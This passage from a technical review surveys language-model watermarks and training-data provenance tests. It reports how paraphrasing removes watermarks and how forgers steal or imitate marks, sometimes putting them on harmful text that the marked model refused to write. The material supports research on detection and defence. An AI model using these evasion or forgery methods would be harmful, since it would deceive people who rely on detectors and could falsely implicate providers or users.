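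Shetty and colleagues use paraphrases without a green list or any other key. In their method, SPECTRA, an ordinary language model writes several paraphrases of each document. A scoring model that has not trained on the data measures how surprising the least expected tokens in each paraphrase are. The owner publishes a paraphrase with a score close to the original's. If a suspect model later trains on the paraphrase, the paraphrase should be less surprising to that model, relative to the original, than it was to the scoring model.

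With 500 documents from each source, less than 0.001% of 5 billion training tokens, SPECTRA's p-values were at least nine orders of magnitude lower for data that a model had trained on than for data it had not trained on. But the test has no random draw to guarantee its validity, so it depends on the assumption that the scoring model behaves as the suspect model would have without the data. Zhang and colleagues warn against this kind of assumption.

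Two criticisms that Shetty and colleagues make of STAMP are not very damaging. They say it needs a large store of private rewrites, but five extra versions of a text take up little space. They also say it separates contaminated models from clean ones by at most three orders of magnitude, but in STAMP's own experiment with abstracts, the p-values were about 3 × 10⁻¹² for the contaminated model and 0.55 for a clean one.

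### The watermark test against plain loss

An owner might skip the rewriting if the model's loss on the original documents were enough to detect training on them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the two approaches in July 2026 using Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their 1,500 documents described invented events, which the model could not have known about from other sources.

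The researchers divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups ("folds") and rewrote each group with its own watermark key. The watermark had a green fraction of 0.5, a logit bias of 4 and a two-token window. Each model trained on half of the groups, mixed into ordinary web text, for 131 million tokens in all, and made between 1 and 16 passes through the marked documents. Each key marked less text when there were more groups, so the researchers could vary the amount of marked text separately from how often the model read it. For every model trained on rewritten documents, they trained a twin on the originals. They used the twins as the clean models for the watermark test and also ran the loss-based tests on them.

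The table gives the AUC for 16 groups, where each case is a whole group and not a single document. Guessing again scores 0.5.

| Passes through the documents | Watermark, documents tested one by one | Watermark, exact training chunks | Raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

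After one pass, the watermark test did little better than guessing, while the raw-loss test was almost always right. In that setting, a key's marked text averaged 71,000 tokens, or about 0.05% of the training data. By eight passes, both tests were nearly perfect.

The two watermark columns differ because of how developers prepare their data. Before training, software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into chunks of equal length, here 4,096 tokens. A chunk may therefore contain a newspaper article straight after an unrelated web page, or start in the middle of the article. Owners can't know where the cuts fell, so they have to test each article by itself. The third column shows how much better the test would work if the owner could recreate the chunks exactly.

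Raw loss did well because it combined many weak signals. After one pass, its AUC was only 0.60 for single documents, but it rose to 0.98 when the researchers combined all the documents in a group of about 94.

In a second experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on 10 billion tokens, which diluted the marked text much further. They used two groups and two keys. They trained some models from scratch and others from the finished Qwen3 model. They either spread the repeated passes evenly over the run or inserted them in bursts. The table shows typical p-values for documents tested one by one.

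| Passes | Share of training tokens | From scratch | Continued from Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.08% | 10⁻⁴⁸ to 10⁻³¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.007 |

After one pass, the continued models look more detectable than they were, because one of the two keys also scored high on clean models. Only 16 passes in bursts fully separated the marked continued models from the clean ones, whereas models trained from scratch showed a clear trace from eight passes. This difference may have contributed to the radioactivity test failing in STAMP's comparison, since Rastogi and colleagues also continued training existing models.

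Raw loss had a perfect AUC in 18 of the 20 settings, including most of those with a single pass. Each AUC comes from only two positive and two negative cases, so random scores would produce a perfect AUC one time in six. The consistency across settings is more convincing than any single result, although the settings reused the same documents.

### Accuracy against assumptions

The loss-based tests were clearly more accurate, but a high AUC doesn't establish that a particular model was trained on the data. To accuse a company, an owner needs a score threshold, and a loss has no built-in one. The owner can set a threshold for a watermark test by knowing how often a model that wasn't trained on the data would pick green tokens, or by ranking the real key's score among those of random keys.

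| Test | Access to the suspect model | What the owner compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity | The likeliest next token | The green share expected by chance, or other random keys |
| STAMP | Token probabilities | Private rewrites of the same documents |
| TRACE | Generated text only | The average score expected by chance |
| SPECTRA | Token probabilities | A scoring model that did not train on the data |
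| Raw loss | Token probabilities | Similar documents that the suspect model certainly did not train on |

Comparison documents were easy to find in the 2026 experiment because every model had trained on some groups and not on others, and all the groups came from one collection. If a newspaper used its newer articles for comparison, they would differ in the people and events they mention, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues describe. Three other methods in the study require even more, since the owner must train reference models to compare with the suspect model. These three had a perfect AUC at the lowest exposure, but few owners could afford to train a close copy of a commercial model or would know enough about the original to do so.

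Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried counting how often a model's most likely next token matched the next one in the document. This test needs the same access as reading mode, but at the lowest exposure it had an AUC of 0.97, against 0.57 for the watermark test, so access alone doesn't explain why the watermark test did worse. The watermark test records only whether the predicted token was green, and half of the vocabulary is green at any position. It ignores whether the prediction was correct, which is the strongest sign of memorisation, but its baseline requires no comparison documents.

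STAMP avoids much of this trade-off, although the study did not include it. Unlike the loss-based tests, it compares the published text with private rewrites, which come from the same source and which no outside model can have read. But the owner has to prepare the rewrites in advance and later get token probabilities from the suspect model, perhaps through a court order.

A newspaper can choose its test after it publishes. If it draws the keys at random, releases one green-list version of each article and keeps five others private, it can later run STAMP on a model whose probabilities are available, or the radioactivity test on one that outputs only its next token. The five private versions require little more than computing time, since only the published version needs an editor.

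## How well does an output watermark survive paraphrasing?

A green-list watermark usually survives light editing, but a language model that rewrites the whole text now removes it more often than not. Whether the watermark can still be detected depends on how many of the original word sequences remain and how long the text is, because each surviving sequence adds a little evidence.

### What a single edit does

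In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text written under the hard rule, with half of the vocabulary on the green list. Every token is green, so the z-score is 31.6. Changing a token can turn it red and, with a one-token window, can also turn the next token red, because the changed token determines the next green list. A student who knew the lists and always picked the most damaging word could produce 400 red tokens with 200 changes. The z-score would still be 2 × (600 − 500) / √1,000, or about 6.3, and the p-value about 1 in 10 billion. Bringing the z-score below 4 would take about 219 such changes. As texts get longer, the share of tokens that has to change approaches a quarter.

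A student who doesn't know the lists weakens the watermark much less. Each changed token has an even chance of being red, and so does the token after it, so 200 scattered changes produce about 200 red tokens and leave a z-score of 19. Lowering the z-score below 4 would take about 440 changes.

The soft rule leaves less room for edits because the text contains red tokens from the start. Suppose 80% of a 200-token answer is green, which gives a z-score of 8.5. If the student changes a quarter of the tokens, none of them adjacent, half of the positions keep their original color and the other half each have a 50% chance of being green. The green share falls to 65% and the z-score to 4.2. A 1,000-token essay with the same initial green share and the same proportion of changes would still have a z-score of 9.5.

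A wider window makes each edit more damaging, because a changed token spoils its own score and the scores of the next $h$ tokens. If a share $e$ of the tokens changes at random, a position keeps its original score with probability $(1-e)^{h+1}$:

| Window width h | 10% of tokens changed | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 42% | 13% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% | 3% |

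Real edits do somewhat less harm than this because people and paraphrasing models tend to change some phrases completely and leave others alone. But the pattern explains why Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend narrow windows, even though a forger can learn them more easily.

A provider can also make a wide window less fragile by changing how it hashes the tokens. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, compared three methods. The ordinary method combines all the tokens in the window, so changing any of them changes the list. The second uses only the token furthest back, which protects against changes elsewhere in the window but not against an inserted or deleted word. The third hashes each token separately and uses the smallest result. If an editor replaces two of the four tokens in a window, there is a 50% chance that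 the smallest result came from one of the other two and that the list stays the same. After a paraphrase by GPT-3.5, the ordinary method worked poorly with wide windows and the other two still worked, although the third made the model's text more repetitive.

### How much text a diluted mark needs

Unless a paraphrase removes every trace of the original wording, it leaves a small excess of green tokens. Let ε be this excess relative to chance, so that a text of $T$ tokens has $\gamma T(1+\varepsilon)$ green ones. The z-score is then

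$$z=\frac{\gamma T\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T\gamma}{1-\gamma}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a green fraction of 25% and a threshold of z = 4, detection requires about 25 tokens if 60% of the original text is green (ε = 1.4). If a paraphrase lowers the green share to 35% (ε = 0.4), detection requires 300 tokens. At 30% (ε = 0.2), it requires 1,200, because halving ε quadruples the number of tokens required.

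At these lengths, the average score just reaches the threshold, so the detector would still miss about half of the texts. To catch 95% of texts with a 35% green share, it would need about 630 tokens rather than 300.

The formula also shows how little of the original has to survive for the watermark to be detected. If 60% of the original was green, a paraphrase that is 30% green has kept only about one in seven of the original scores. But if nothing survives, ε is zero and the watermark can't be detected however long the text is. A student's essay also has a fixed length, so the teacher can't collect more text to test.

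### The 2023 tests

Two groups of researchers argued in 2023 that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks. Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model, and Sadasivan and colleagues also made a theoretical argument. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) credits both groups with showing that paraphrased text can escape detection, and adds that translating a text into another language and back weakens the watermark.

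In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that paraphrasing mostly raises the amount of text a detector needs. They watermarked text from LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a one-token window, then paraphrased it with GPT-3.5 and DIPPER. The AUC for telling watermarked texts from human ones was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were originally 600 tokens long. GPT-3.5 made detection harder partly by summarising, which cut the 600-token texts to about 300.

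Even a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would not be much use to a teacher. If the scores of watermarked and human texts are normally distributed with equal variance, it would detect about 30% of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and fewer than 1% of them at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Fourteen graduate students also rewrote marked answers by hand, trying to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The three best would each win a $100 gift certificate. The students did better than either model, but on average the detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the dilution formula, that corresponds to a green share of about 31.5% instead of 25%. Results varied a lot among the students. The detector found the watermark in two students' text after about 250 tokens, while one strong paraphraser had not submitted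 enough text for it to be detected.

This result is weaker evidence about a single essay than it appears. The watermark was stronger than in the other tests (δ = 4), and in a separate comparison people preferred unmarked answers to ones marked at that strength in 109 of 177 cases. The researchers used only answers that had z-scores above 9 before rewriting, and they reached 800 tokens by combining several answers rewritten by the same person. A teacher would likewise have to combine several pieces of one student's work.

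Someone can also dilute a watermark by pasting marked passages into a longer human text without rewriting them. Suppose a 1,000-token essay contains one marked block of 100 tokens, 60 of which are green. The z-score is only 2.6 for the whole essay but 8.1 for the block alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore tried a detector called WinMax, which calculates the z-score of every continuous stretch of text and reports the highest. This also raises the scores of human text, so they set the threshold using unmarked texts. WinMax did about as well as the ordinary detector in most cases and much better when only 10% of the text was marked. Their paper is inconsistent about how much pasting weakens detection. For 600-token documents that were one-quarter marked, the introduction reports an AUC above 0.95, but the results section reports one below 0.85.

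Krishna and colleagues proposed that the provider instead store everything its model writes and search it for text similar to the document being checked. In the 2023 tests, this worked as well as the watermark on paraphrases, or better, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. It did worse than the watermark when model output was pasted into a longer document, because a document written mostly by someone else doesn't resemble the stored answer.

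### Can any watermark resist a determined attacker?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that a perfect paraphraser, one that picks at random from all texts with the same content, would remove any watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues answer that nobody had demonstrated such a paraphraser, and cite another group's proof that any remaining difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text becomes detectable with enough text. These positions are compatible, since the proof applies only if paraphrasing leaves some difference. The two groups disagree about how close real paraphrasers come to leaving none.

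Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a more general result. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark only has to resist certain kinds of change, such as a limited number of edits. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions:

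1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original request.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other within a practical number of steps.

In the proof, an attacker keeps making small changes to the text and rejects any that lower its quality. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the model's original output, so it doesn't depend on the secret key either. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will then flag it at most 1% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermark the provider uses.

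Both assumptions are plausible for an essay. Judging an essay is usually easier than writing one, and a student can ask a second model to do the judging. The second assumption fails when a question has only one acceptable answer, but that answer can't be watermarked either, because there are no alternatives to choose from. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to gain a further advantage as models improve, because better models judge quality better.

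The theorem requires the final text to match the original in quality, but not in meaning. A student may be happy with a different essay that earns the same grade, but someone who wants to republish a particular report without its watermark might end up with different contents. The theorem also doesn't establish how much work an attacker would have to do in practice. If good answers form separate clusters with few paths between them, getting from one cluster to another through small changes could take a very long time. The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks either, so a provider can still expect to catch people who copy text and change a few words.

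Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on text from Llama 2 7B. It lowered the average z-score of a green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6, and that of Unigram, a version with one fixed green list, from 8.2 to 1.5. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better, averaging about −0.09 on a scale from −1 (original much better) to +1 (changed text much better). But that average covers only the texts on which the attack had succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often removal spoiled a text.

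### What current paraphrasers do

The most useful recent comparison is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*. They applied six kinds of watermark to text from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then attacked the text in several ways. They set each detector to target a false-positive rate of 1%. They counted how often an attack removed a detected mark, and how often it did so while leaving a text that an automatic judge scored at least 3 out of 5. The second count matters because it is easy to remove a watermark by ruining the text.

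The table shows the range across the three models when a general-purpose language model rewrote continuations of web pages. The last column is a share of all texts, including those whose watermark the detector missed even before the rewriting.

| Watermark | Detected before rewriting | Detected marks removed | Mark removed and quality acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 92–100% | 67–88% | 57–78% |
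| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 77–86% | 75–98% | 53–78% |
| SIR (green list based on meaning) | 55–91% | 69–96% | 40–63% |
| SynthID-Text | 93–99% | 81–97% | 76–85% |

The SynthID-Text row is the most relevant to commercial chatbots, since Gemini and Claude both use this kind of watermark. But Li and colleagues tested an open-source copy with a simple detector on much smaller models, so the companies' own systems may do better. On a set of everyday instructions, the detector found the watermark in only 113 of 200 answers before rewriting, and rewriting removed it from 112 of those. OpenAI's watermark also seems fragile. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

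Rewriting the whole text was generally more effective than targeted editing when the result also had to be of acceptable quality. One attack, which uses the model's token scores to decide which words to replace, removed the SynthID-Text mark from 186 of 191 passages by two of the models, but only 49 of the results passed the quality check. Ordinary rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of the results passed. *Vaporizer* (2026) similarly reports, from a smaller test with 100 prompts, that swapping in synonyms removes fewer watermarks than rewriting by a neural network and damages the text more. Replacing words one at a time leaves much of the surrounding wording, and therefore much of the watermark, in place.

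The *MarkSec* results also support the warning about wide windows. For one model, the best general attack removed the green-list mark while keeping acceptable quality in about 60% of texts when the window was one token wide, and in 80% when it was three. Gathering information about the watermark first helped attackers surprisingly little in removing it. The best method that did so beat general rewriting by 13 percentage points in one setting and 3 in another, but was slightly behind in two more. A different method used such information to forge the mark in at least 98% of attempts.

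These tests provide little evidence about long texts, because the rewrites were at most 256 tokens long. If ε is 0.2, a 250-token rewrite has an average z-score below 2 and will usually escape detection, while a 2,500-token essay with the same ε would score almost 6. The tests also used a language model, not a person, to judge quality.

Even a small model can paraphrase text well enough to hide the watermark in many cases. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a green-list variant for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The variant selects positions to mark based on this routing. After a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector found the mark in 35% of those from one model and 57% of those from another. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark.

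### Marks tied to meaning

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text, so several researchers have tried to base the watermark on meaning. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

SIR, one of the watermarks in the table above, keeps the green list but chooses it from an embedding of the preceding text instead of a hash of the last few tokens. If a student changes "the weather was cold and" to "it was chilly and", the embedding changes only a little, so the list stays nearly the same. But if the student also replaces the next word, "grey", with "dull", the new word may well not be on the list. This is probably one reason SIR was not clearly harder to remove than the ordinary green list. *OpenStamp* (2026), a watermark for open models, also ties its word choices to meaning. After paraphrasing,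 it was easier to detect than SIR on both models tested, and it lost some of this robustness without the component that tracks meaning.

Other schemes mark whole sentences. In SemStamp, the meaning of one sentence determines which region of possible meanings is green for the next. The model writes several candidate sentences and keeps one that falls in the green region. The detector then counts how many sentences fall in their green regions. Replacing "grey" with "dull" no longer matters much, because the sentence still means the same thing.

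However, SemStamp has the same weakness as a green list with a wide window, but with sentences in place of tokens. If a paraphraser splits a sentence in two or merges two into one, it changes the region for the sentence that follows. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the originals. At a false-positive rate of 5%, SemStamp's detection rate on summaries of books fell from 91% to 22% after such a paraphrase. Simply deleting a fifth of the sentences lowered it to around 50%.

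*AliMark* avoids this chain by assigning each sentence its own part of a fixed secret sequence of zeros and ones:

1. The provider picks eight secret directions in the space of embeddings. A sentence gets a 1 for each direction its embedding points towards and a 0 for each it points away from, which makes eight bits.
2. For each new sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the software keeps the one whose bits best match the next eight in the secret sequence.
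3. To test a text, the detector extracts its bits and lines them up with the secret sequence, allowing for missing or extra sentences. It also tries every version of the text with one sentence split or two neighbours merged, and reports the best match.

If the eight bits were independent and evenly balanced, a candidate would match all of them one time in 256, and a set of 64 candidates would contain a perfect match about 22% of the time. The software therefore often has to use a partial match, but a few wrong bits per sentence do little harm when the detector combines a dozen sentences.

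Li and colleagues compared several watermarks on texts of about 12 sentences, written by three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the range of detection rates across models and kinds of text, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | After sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | After whole-text paraphrase (DIPPER or GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| SynthID-Text | 0–45% | 0–6% |
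| SIR | 0–60% | 0–17% |
| SemStamp | 41–78% | 5–31% |
| AliMark | 66–96% | 29–60% |

The sentence-level marks clearly did better, but the green-list results deserve some caution. The AUC for paraphrased green-list text ranged from 0.41 to 0.80, much lower than in the 2023 tests, probably partly because the paraphrasing was heavier. But in 10 of the 28 combinations of model, kind of text and paraphraser, the AUC was below 0.5, so paraphrased marked text tended to score lower than human writing. Removing the watermark completely should lower the AUC only to 0.5, so something else about the texts or the settings must have affected the scores.

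Even *AliMark* missed at least 40% of the texts after a whole-text paraphrase, and both paraphrasers tested are several years old. Its detector can undo only one split or merge at a time. When Li and colleagues let it undo a split and a merge together, detection got slightly worse because the extra attempts also produced better matches in human text.

Its limited robustness depends on the model writing 64 versions of every sentence, although the software can share some of the computation between them. Cutting the number to 8 reduced detection of the book summaries paraphrased by GPT-3.5 from 67% to 30%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Sentence-level marks also need longer texts, since a paragraph of a hundred tokens may have only four sentences. On four-sentence summaries, *AliMark* detected the watermark in 97% of unaltered texts but only 29% after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them.

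The theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand* also applies to these schemes. A watermark tied to meaning works only as long as the attacker has to keep that meaning. A student, for example, can hand in an essay that makes different points if it will earn the same grade.

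## Can someone forge an output watermark?

Anyone can change a few words of a watermarked text, usually without removing the watermark. Researchers without the secret key have also produced entirely new texts that a green-list detector identifies as watermarked. In both cases, people may blame the provider for something its model did not write. If someone posts dangerous medical advice with Gemini's watermark, readers who trust the detector will think Google's model wrote it.

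A low p-value does not protect the provider from forgery, because it is only evidence against coincidence. Forged text doesn't match the green lists by coincidence, since the forger has either learned something about the lists or reused words that the provider's software chose.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes two further harms. Some watermarks also encode a customer's identity, so a forger could incriminate a particular user. A company could also use the possibility of forgery as an excuse, for example by blaming a forger for the medical advice when its own model wrote it.

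### Changing a few words of marked text

In piggyback spoofing, the forger edits a genuine watermarked text so that its meaning changes but most of its words stay. This works because changing a single word can mislead a reader without removing much of the evidence that the detector adds up across the whole text. Suppose half of the vocabulary is on the green list and a 200-token answer has 160 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.5. With a one-token window, replacing three separate tokens affects at most six scores. Even if all six go from green to red, the z-score is still 7.6.

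In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-7B to answer 500 prompts with watermarked text of up to 200 tokens. They then had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each text to make it false or reverse its meaning. After the edits, 94% of the texts still had a z-score above 4. The researchers read 100 of the edited texts and judged 92 to be fluent and either false or contrary to the original. In one example, the edits turned Alan Turing into an American born in 1950 in a short biography, and the z-score stayed at 5.98.

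They also found that a forger could add toxic words amounting to more than 20% of the median text's length, or about 40 in a 200-token text, and the text would still test positive. This is consistent with the example above. Each inserted token is green half the time and also changes the next token's green list, so 40 scattered insertions leave about 168 green tokens out of 240, which gives a z-score of 6.2.

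The forger needs only one marked answer from the provider's model, but has to find or request one close to the text they want. A provider that stores its outputs, as Krishna and colleagues proposed for detecting paraphrases, could also produce the original and show what the forger changed.

### Working out which words are green

The second route lets a forger write about anything. The forger compares word frequencies in marked and unmarked text. In the weather example, "grey" should follow "cold and" in about 15 of 20 marked sentences but only 5 of 20 unmarked ones, so the forger can guess that "grey" is on the green list after "cold and".

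A forger can imitate the watermark without learning the key or having a complete record of the green lists. With a green fraction of 25% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector flags a 450-token text as watermarked if about 31% of its tokens are green. Partial knowledge of common word sequences can be enough to reach that percentage.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev automated this comparison in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). Their simulated forger knew what kind of watermark the provider used but had no access to the detector or to unmarked text from the provider's model. It collected 30,000 marked answers of up to 800 tokens, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. It took the unmarked frequencies from another company's open model, then used that model to write forgeries that favoured words the comparison suggested were green.

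Jovanović and colleagues tried to forge a green-list watermark with a three-token window, a version researchers had thought safe from forgery. They counted a forgery as successful only if it passed the detector at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 rated it at least 6.5 out of 10. Just over 80% succeeded when the forger used Mistral-7B. The success rate levelled off at around 10,000 collected answers.

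The forgeries worked equally well for harmful requests. One of the marked models refused all of these requests, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. The forger could therefore learn the mark from harmless answers and put it on text that the provider's model would refuse to write.

Li and colleagues later got very different results with the same method. For *MarkSec*, they used it to produce 100 texts for each of four green-list settings, and the detector accepted at most one text per setting. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the texts produced with De-Mark, a method that sends many short queries to the marked model, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and rated adequate in quality by an automatic judge. The two studies used different models and settings, so the 80% success rate may not carry over to other systems.

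### Training a model to imitate the mark

Radioactivity can help a forger as well as a provider, because a model trained on marked answers writes faintly marked text itself. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) isolate and strengthen this mark. They compare the model's logits before and after training on the marked answers and average the differences over many contexts. What the model learned about particular subjects varies between contexts and mostly cancels out, while the watermark favours the same words whenever a window recurs. They then magnify the average difference and add it to the logits of a copy without that training.

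The researchers used 10,000 marked samples and kept 100 of them for testing. The watermark had a green fraction of 0.5 and a logit bias of 3. The table shows the share of texts that the detector accepted at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

| Marked model and imitator | Kind of text | Genuine marked text | Imitator's ordinary text | Forged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, imitated by 3 billion | Book reports | 75% | 9% | 70% |
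| 8 billion parameters, imitated by 3 billion | Creative writing | 82% | 14% | 93% |
| 3 billion parameters, imitated by 1 billion | Book reports | 79% | 8% | 99% |
| 3 billion parameters, imitated by 1 billion | Creative writing | 68% | 11% | 86% |

The forgeries often passed more easily than genuine text. However, the detector also accepted 8% to 14% of the imitators' ordinary text, when it should have accepted about 1%, so its threshold was too lenient. The paper gives two figures for the forgeries in the second row, 93% and 76%. Forgeries made with the word-frequency method of Jovanović and colleagues passed 10% to 42% of the time in the same tests.

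An and colleagues also tried to imitate SynthID-Text, the kind of watermark that Gemini and Claude use. At least 84% of the forged creative writing passed, but only 6% to 13% of the forged book reports did, about the same as for unmarked text. Imitation was also harder when the marked model came from a different family, with 43% to 55% of green-list forgeries passing.

In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used only 100 pairs of texts to learn to forge watermarks. Each pair was an unmarked text of about 500 tokens and the marked model's rewrite of it, so the two differed mostly in wording. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite texts, rewarding it for wording typical of the marked versions and for keeping the meaning. The reward for wording was larger where several words were plausible, because a watermark has most of its effect there. When they weighted every position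 equally, the success rate of forgeries against one variant of the green list fell from 57% to 36%.

They tested the model on 400 new texts and counted a rewrite as successful if the detector accepted it and its meaning was close enough to the original on an automatic measure. Against the green list, 58% of the model's rewrites succeeded, compared with 57% for ordinary imitation training on 10,000 pairs. Against PF, a sampling-based watermark, the model succeeded 62% of the time and imitation training 6%.

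The PF result is hard to interpret. Doubling the training set to 200 pairs lowered the success rate to 25%. A model trained only on a green-list variant also forged the PF watermark in 47% of cases, although text with one watermark contains no information about the other's key if the keys are independent. The PF detector may therefore respond partly to the style of the rewrites, or the two watermarks may have shared some randomness.

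Huang and colleagues also show why detector scores alone can exaggerate a forger's success. They adapted DITTO to rewriting and tested it on a green-list variant. The detector accepted 94% of the rewrites, but only 56% were also close enough in meaning to the original.

### Why resistance to editing helps forgers

Pang and colleagues call a watermark robust if the detector still flags nearly every text within a given number of edits of a watermarked one. Such a detector also has to flag harmful versions within that distance, because it scores tokens and can't detect why someone changed them. A forger can therefore make a watermarked text harmful by replacing a few words, and the watermark will survive just as it does when a student swaps in synonyms. This applies to any watermark that tolerates edits, including those that large providers use.

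A narrow window helps the watermark survive paraphrasing, but it gives a forger fewer lists to learn and more examples of each. Jovanović and colleagues measured both effects. In the table, "forged" is judged by the same standard as before, and the forger's model is Mistral-7B. "Removed" means that a rewrite by the paraphraser DIPPER escaped detection and kept the original meaning. The texts averaged over 1,000 tokens before rewriting.

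| Watermark | Forged | Removed by DIPPER alone | Removed by DIPPER with stolen information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Green list, one-token window | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| Green list, three tokens, smallest hash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Green list, three tokens, combined hash | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The last two watermarks use the same number of preceding tokens but hash them differently. The first uses the smallest hash, and this version also hashes the candidate word itself. It survives edits better because a single token decides the list. For the same reason, a forger can learn from sequences that match only part of a window. When Jovanović and colleagues left out this partial evidence, forging success fell from about 80% to below 50%. The second watermark's combined hash depends on all three tokens, which makes it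 harder to forge but much easier to remove.

Jovanović and colleagues argue that the trade-off does not hold, because a forger who has learned the green words can also avoid them when paraphrasing. The last column supports this for a well-prepared attacker, who can both forge and remove all four watermarks most of the time. But most students won't collect 10,000 answers first, and the trade-off remains against an ordinary paraphrase.

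A provider could switch between several secret keys, so the preferences a forger observes partly cancel out. Pang and colleagues tested this against a forger with 2.2 million marked tokens. Forging succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three, and almost never with more than seven. However, an attacker can ask for the next word in the same sentence many times and average over the keys, which approximately recovers the model's unmarked probabilities. This removed the watermark in 36% of cases with three keys and over 97% with more than seven. Jovanović and colleagues report that forgery can still succeed with several keys, but they allowed the forger to collect more text.

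A public detector also helps forgers, who can try several candidate words at each step and keep one that raises the score. When Pang and colleagues gave a forger access to a detector that returned exact scores, 98% of the green-list forgeries passed, after about three queries per token. They then added noise to the scores. A secret key and the submitted text determined the noise, so the forger could not average it away by repeating a query. Forging success fell to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise gave less protection against watermark removal. Limiting access to the detector, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, also makes this kind of forgery harder.

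### Finding traces of a forger's incomplete knowledge

A provider may be able to recognise a forgery that has passed the detector. A forger who has learned from samples knows more about common word sequences than rare ones, so forged text tends to have more of its green words in common sequences. The provider's own software has the key, so it can favour green words just as strongly in rare sequences.

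Gloaguen and colleagues turn this difference into a test:

1. The provider marks each token as green or red, and measures how common the token and its window are in a large collection of ordinary text.
2. It calculates the correlation between the two.
3. It has its own model continue the text's first 25 tokens with the watermark on, and calculates the same correlation for the new text.
4. It tests whether the two correlations differ by more than chance would explain.

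The third step is needed because genuine text can also show some correlation. When only one word fits, the sequence is probably common and the watermark has little effect on the choice.

This test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the provider's watermarking software produced the text. A false positive would label a genuine text as forged and let the provider disown it. The table gives the share of forgeries detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The imitation models trained on 640,000 watermarked samples.

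| Forgery method | Window width h | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Word frequencies | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Word frequencies | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The detection rates in the second row are consistent with a difference of only about 0.1 between the correlations in forged and genuine text. This difference is hard to see in one news article, so the provider may have to combine several texts from the same source. The longer texts in these experiments combined separate passages of 50 to 400 tokens.

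The test's false-positive rate stayed close to its target in the experiments, including for genuine text that people had edited. But the test isn't guaranteed to catch a new kind of forger. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who chose queries to fill gaps in their own knowledge might leave weaker traces. The test also isn't designed for piggyback spoofing, because the provider's software chose nearly all the words in such a text. Finally, the test requires the secret key, so outsiders would have to trust a provider that has an interest in the result.

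### Making a wide window survive edits

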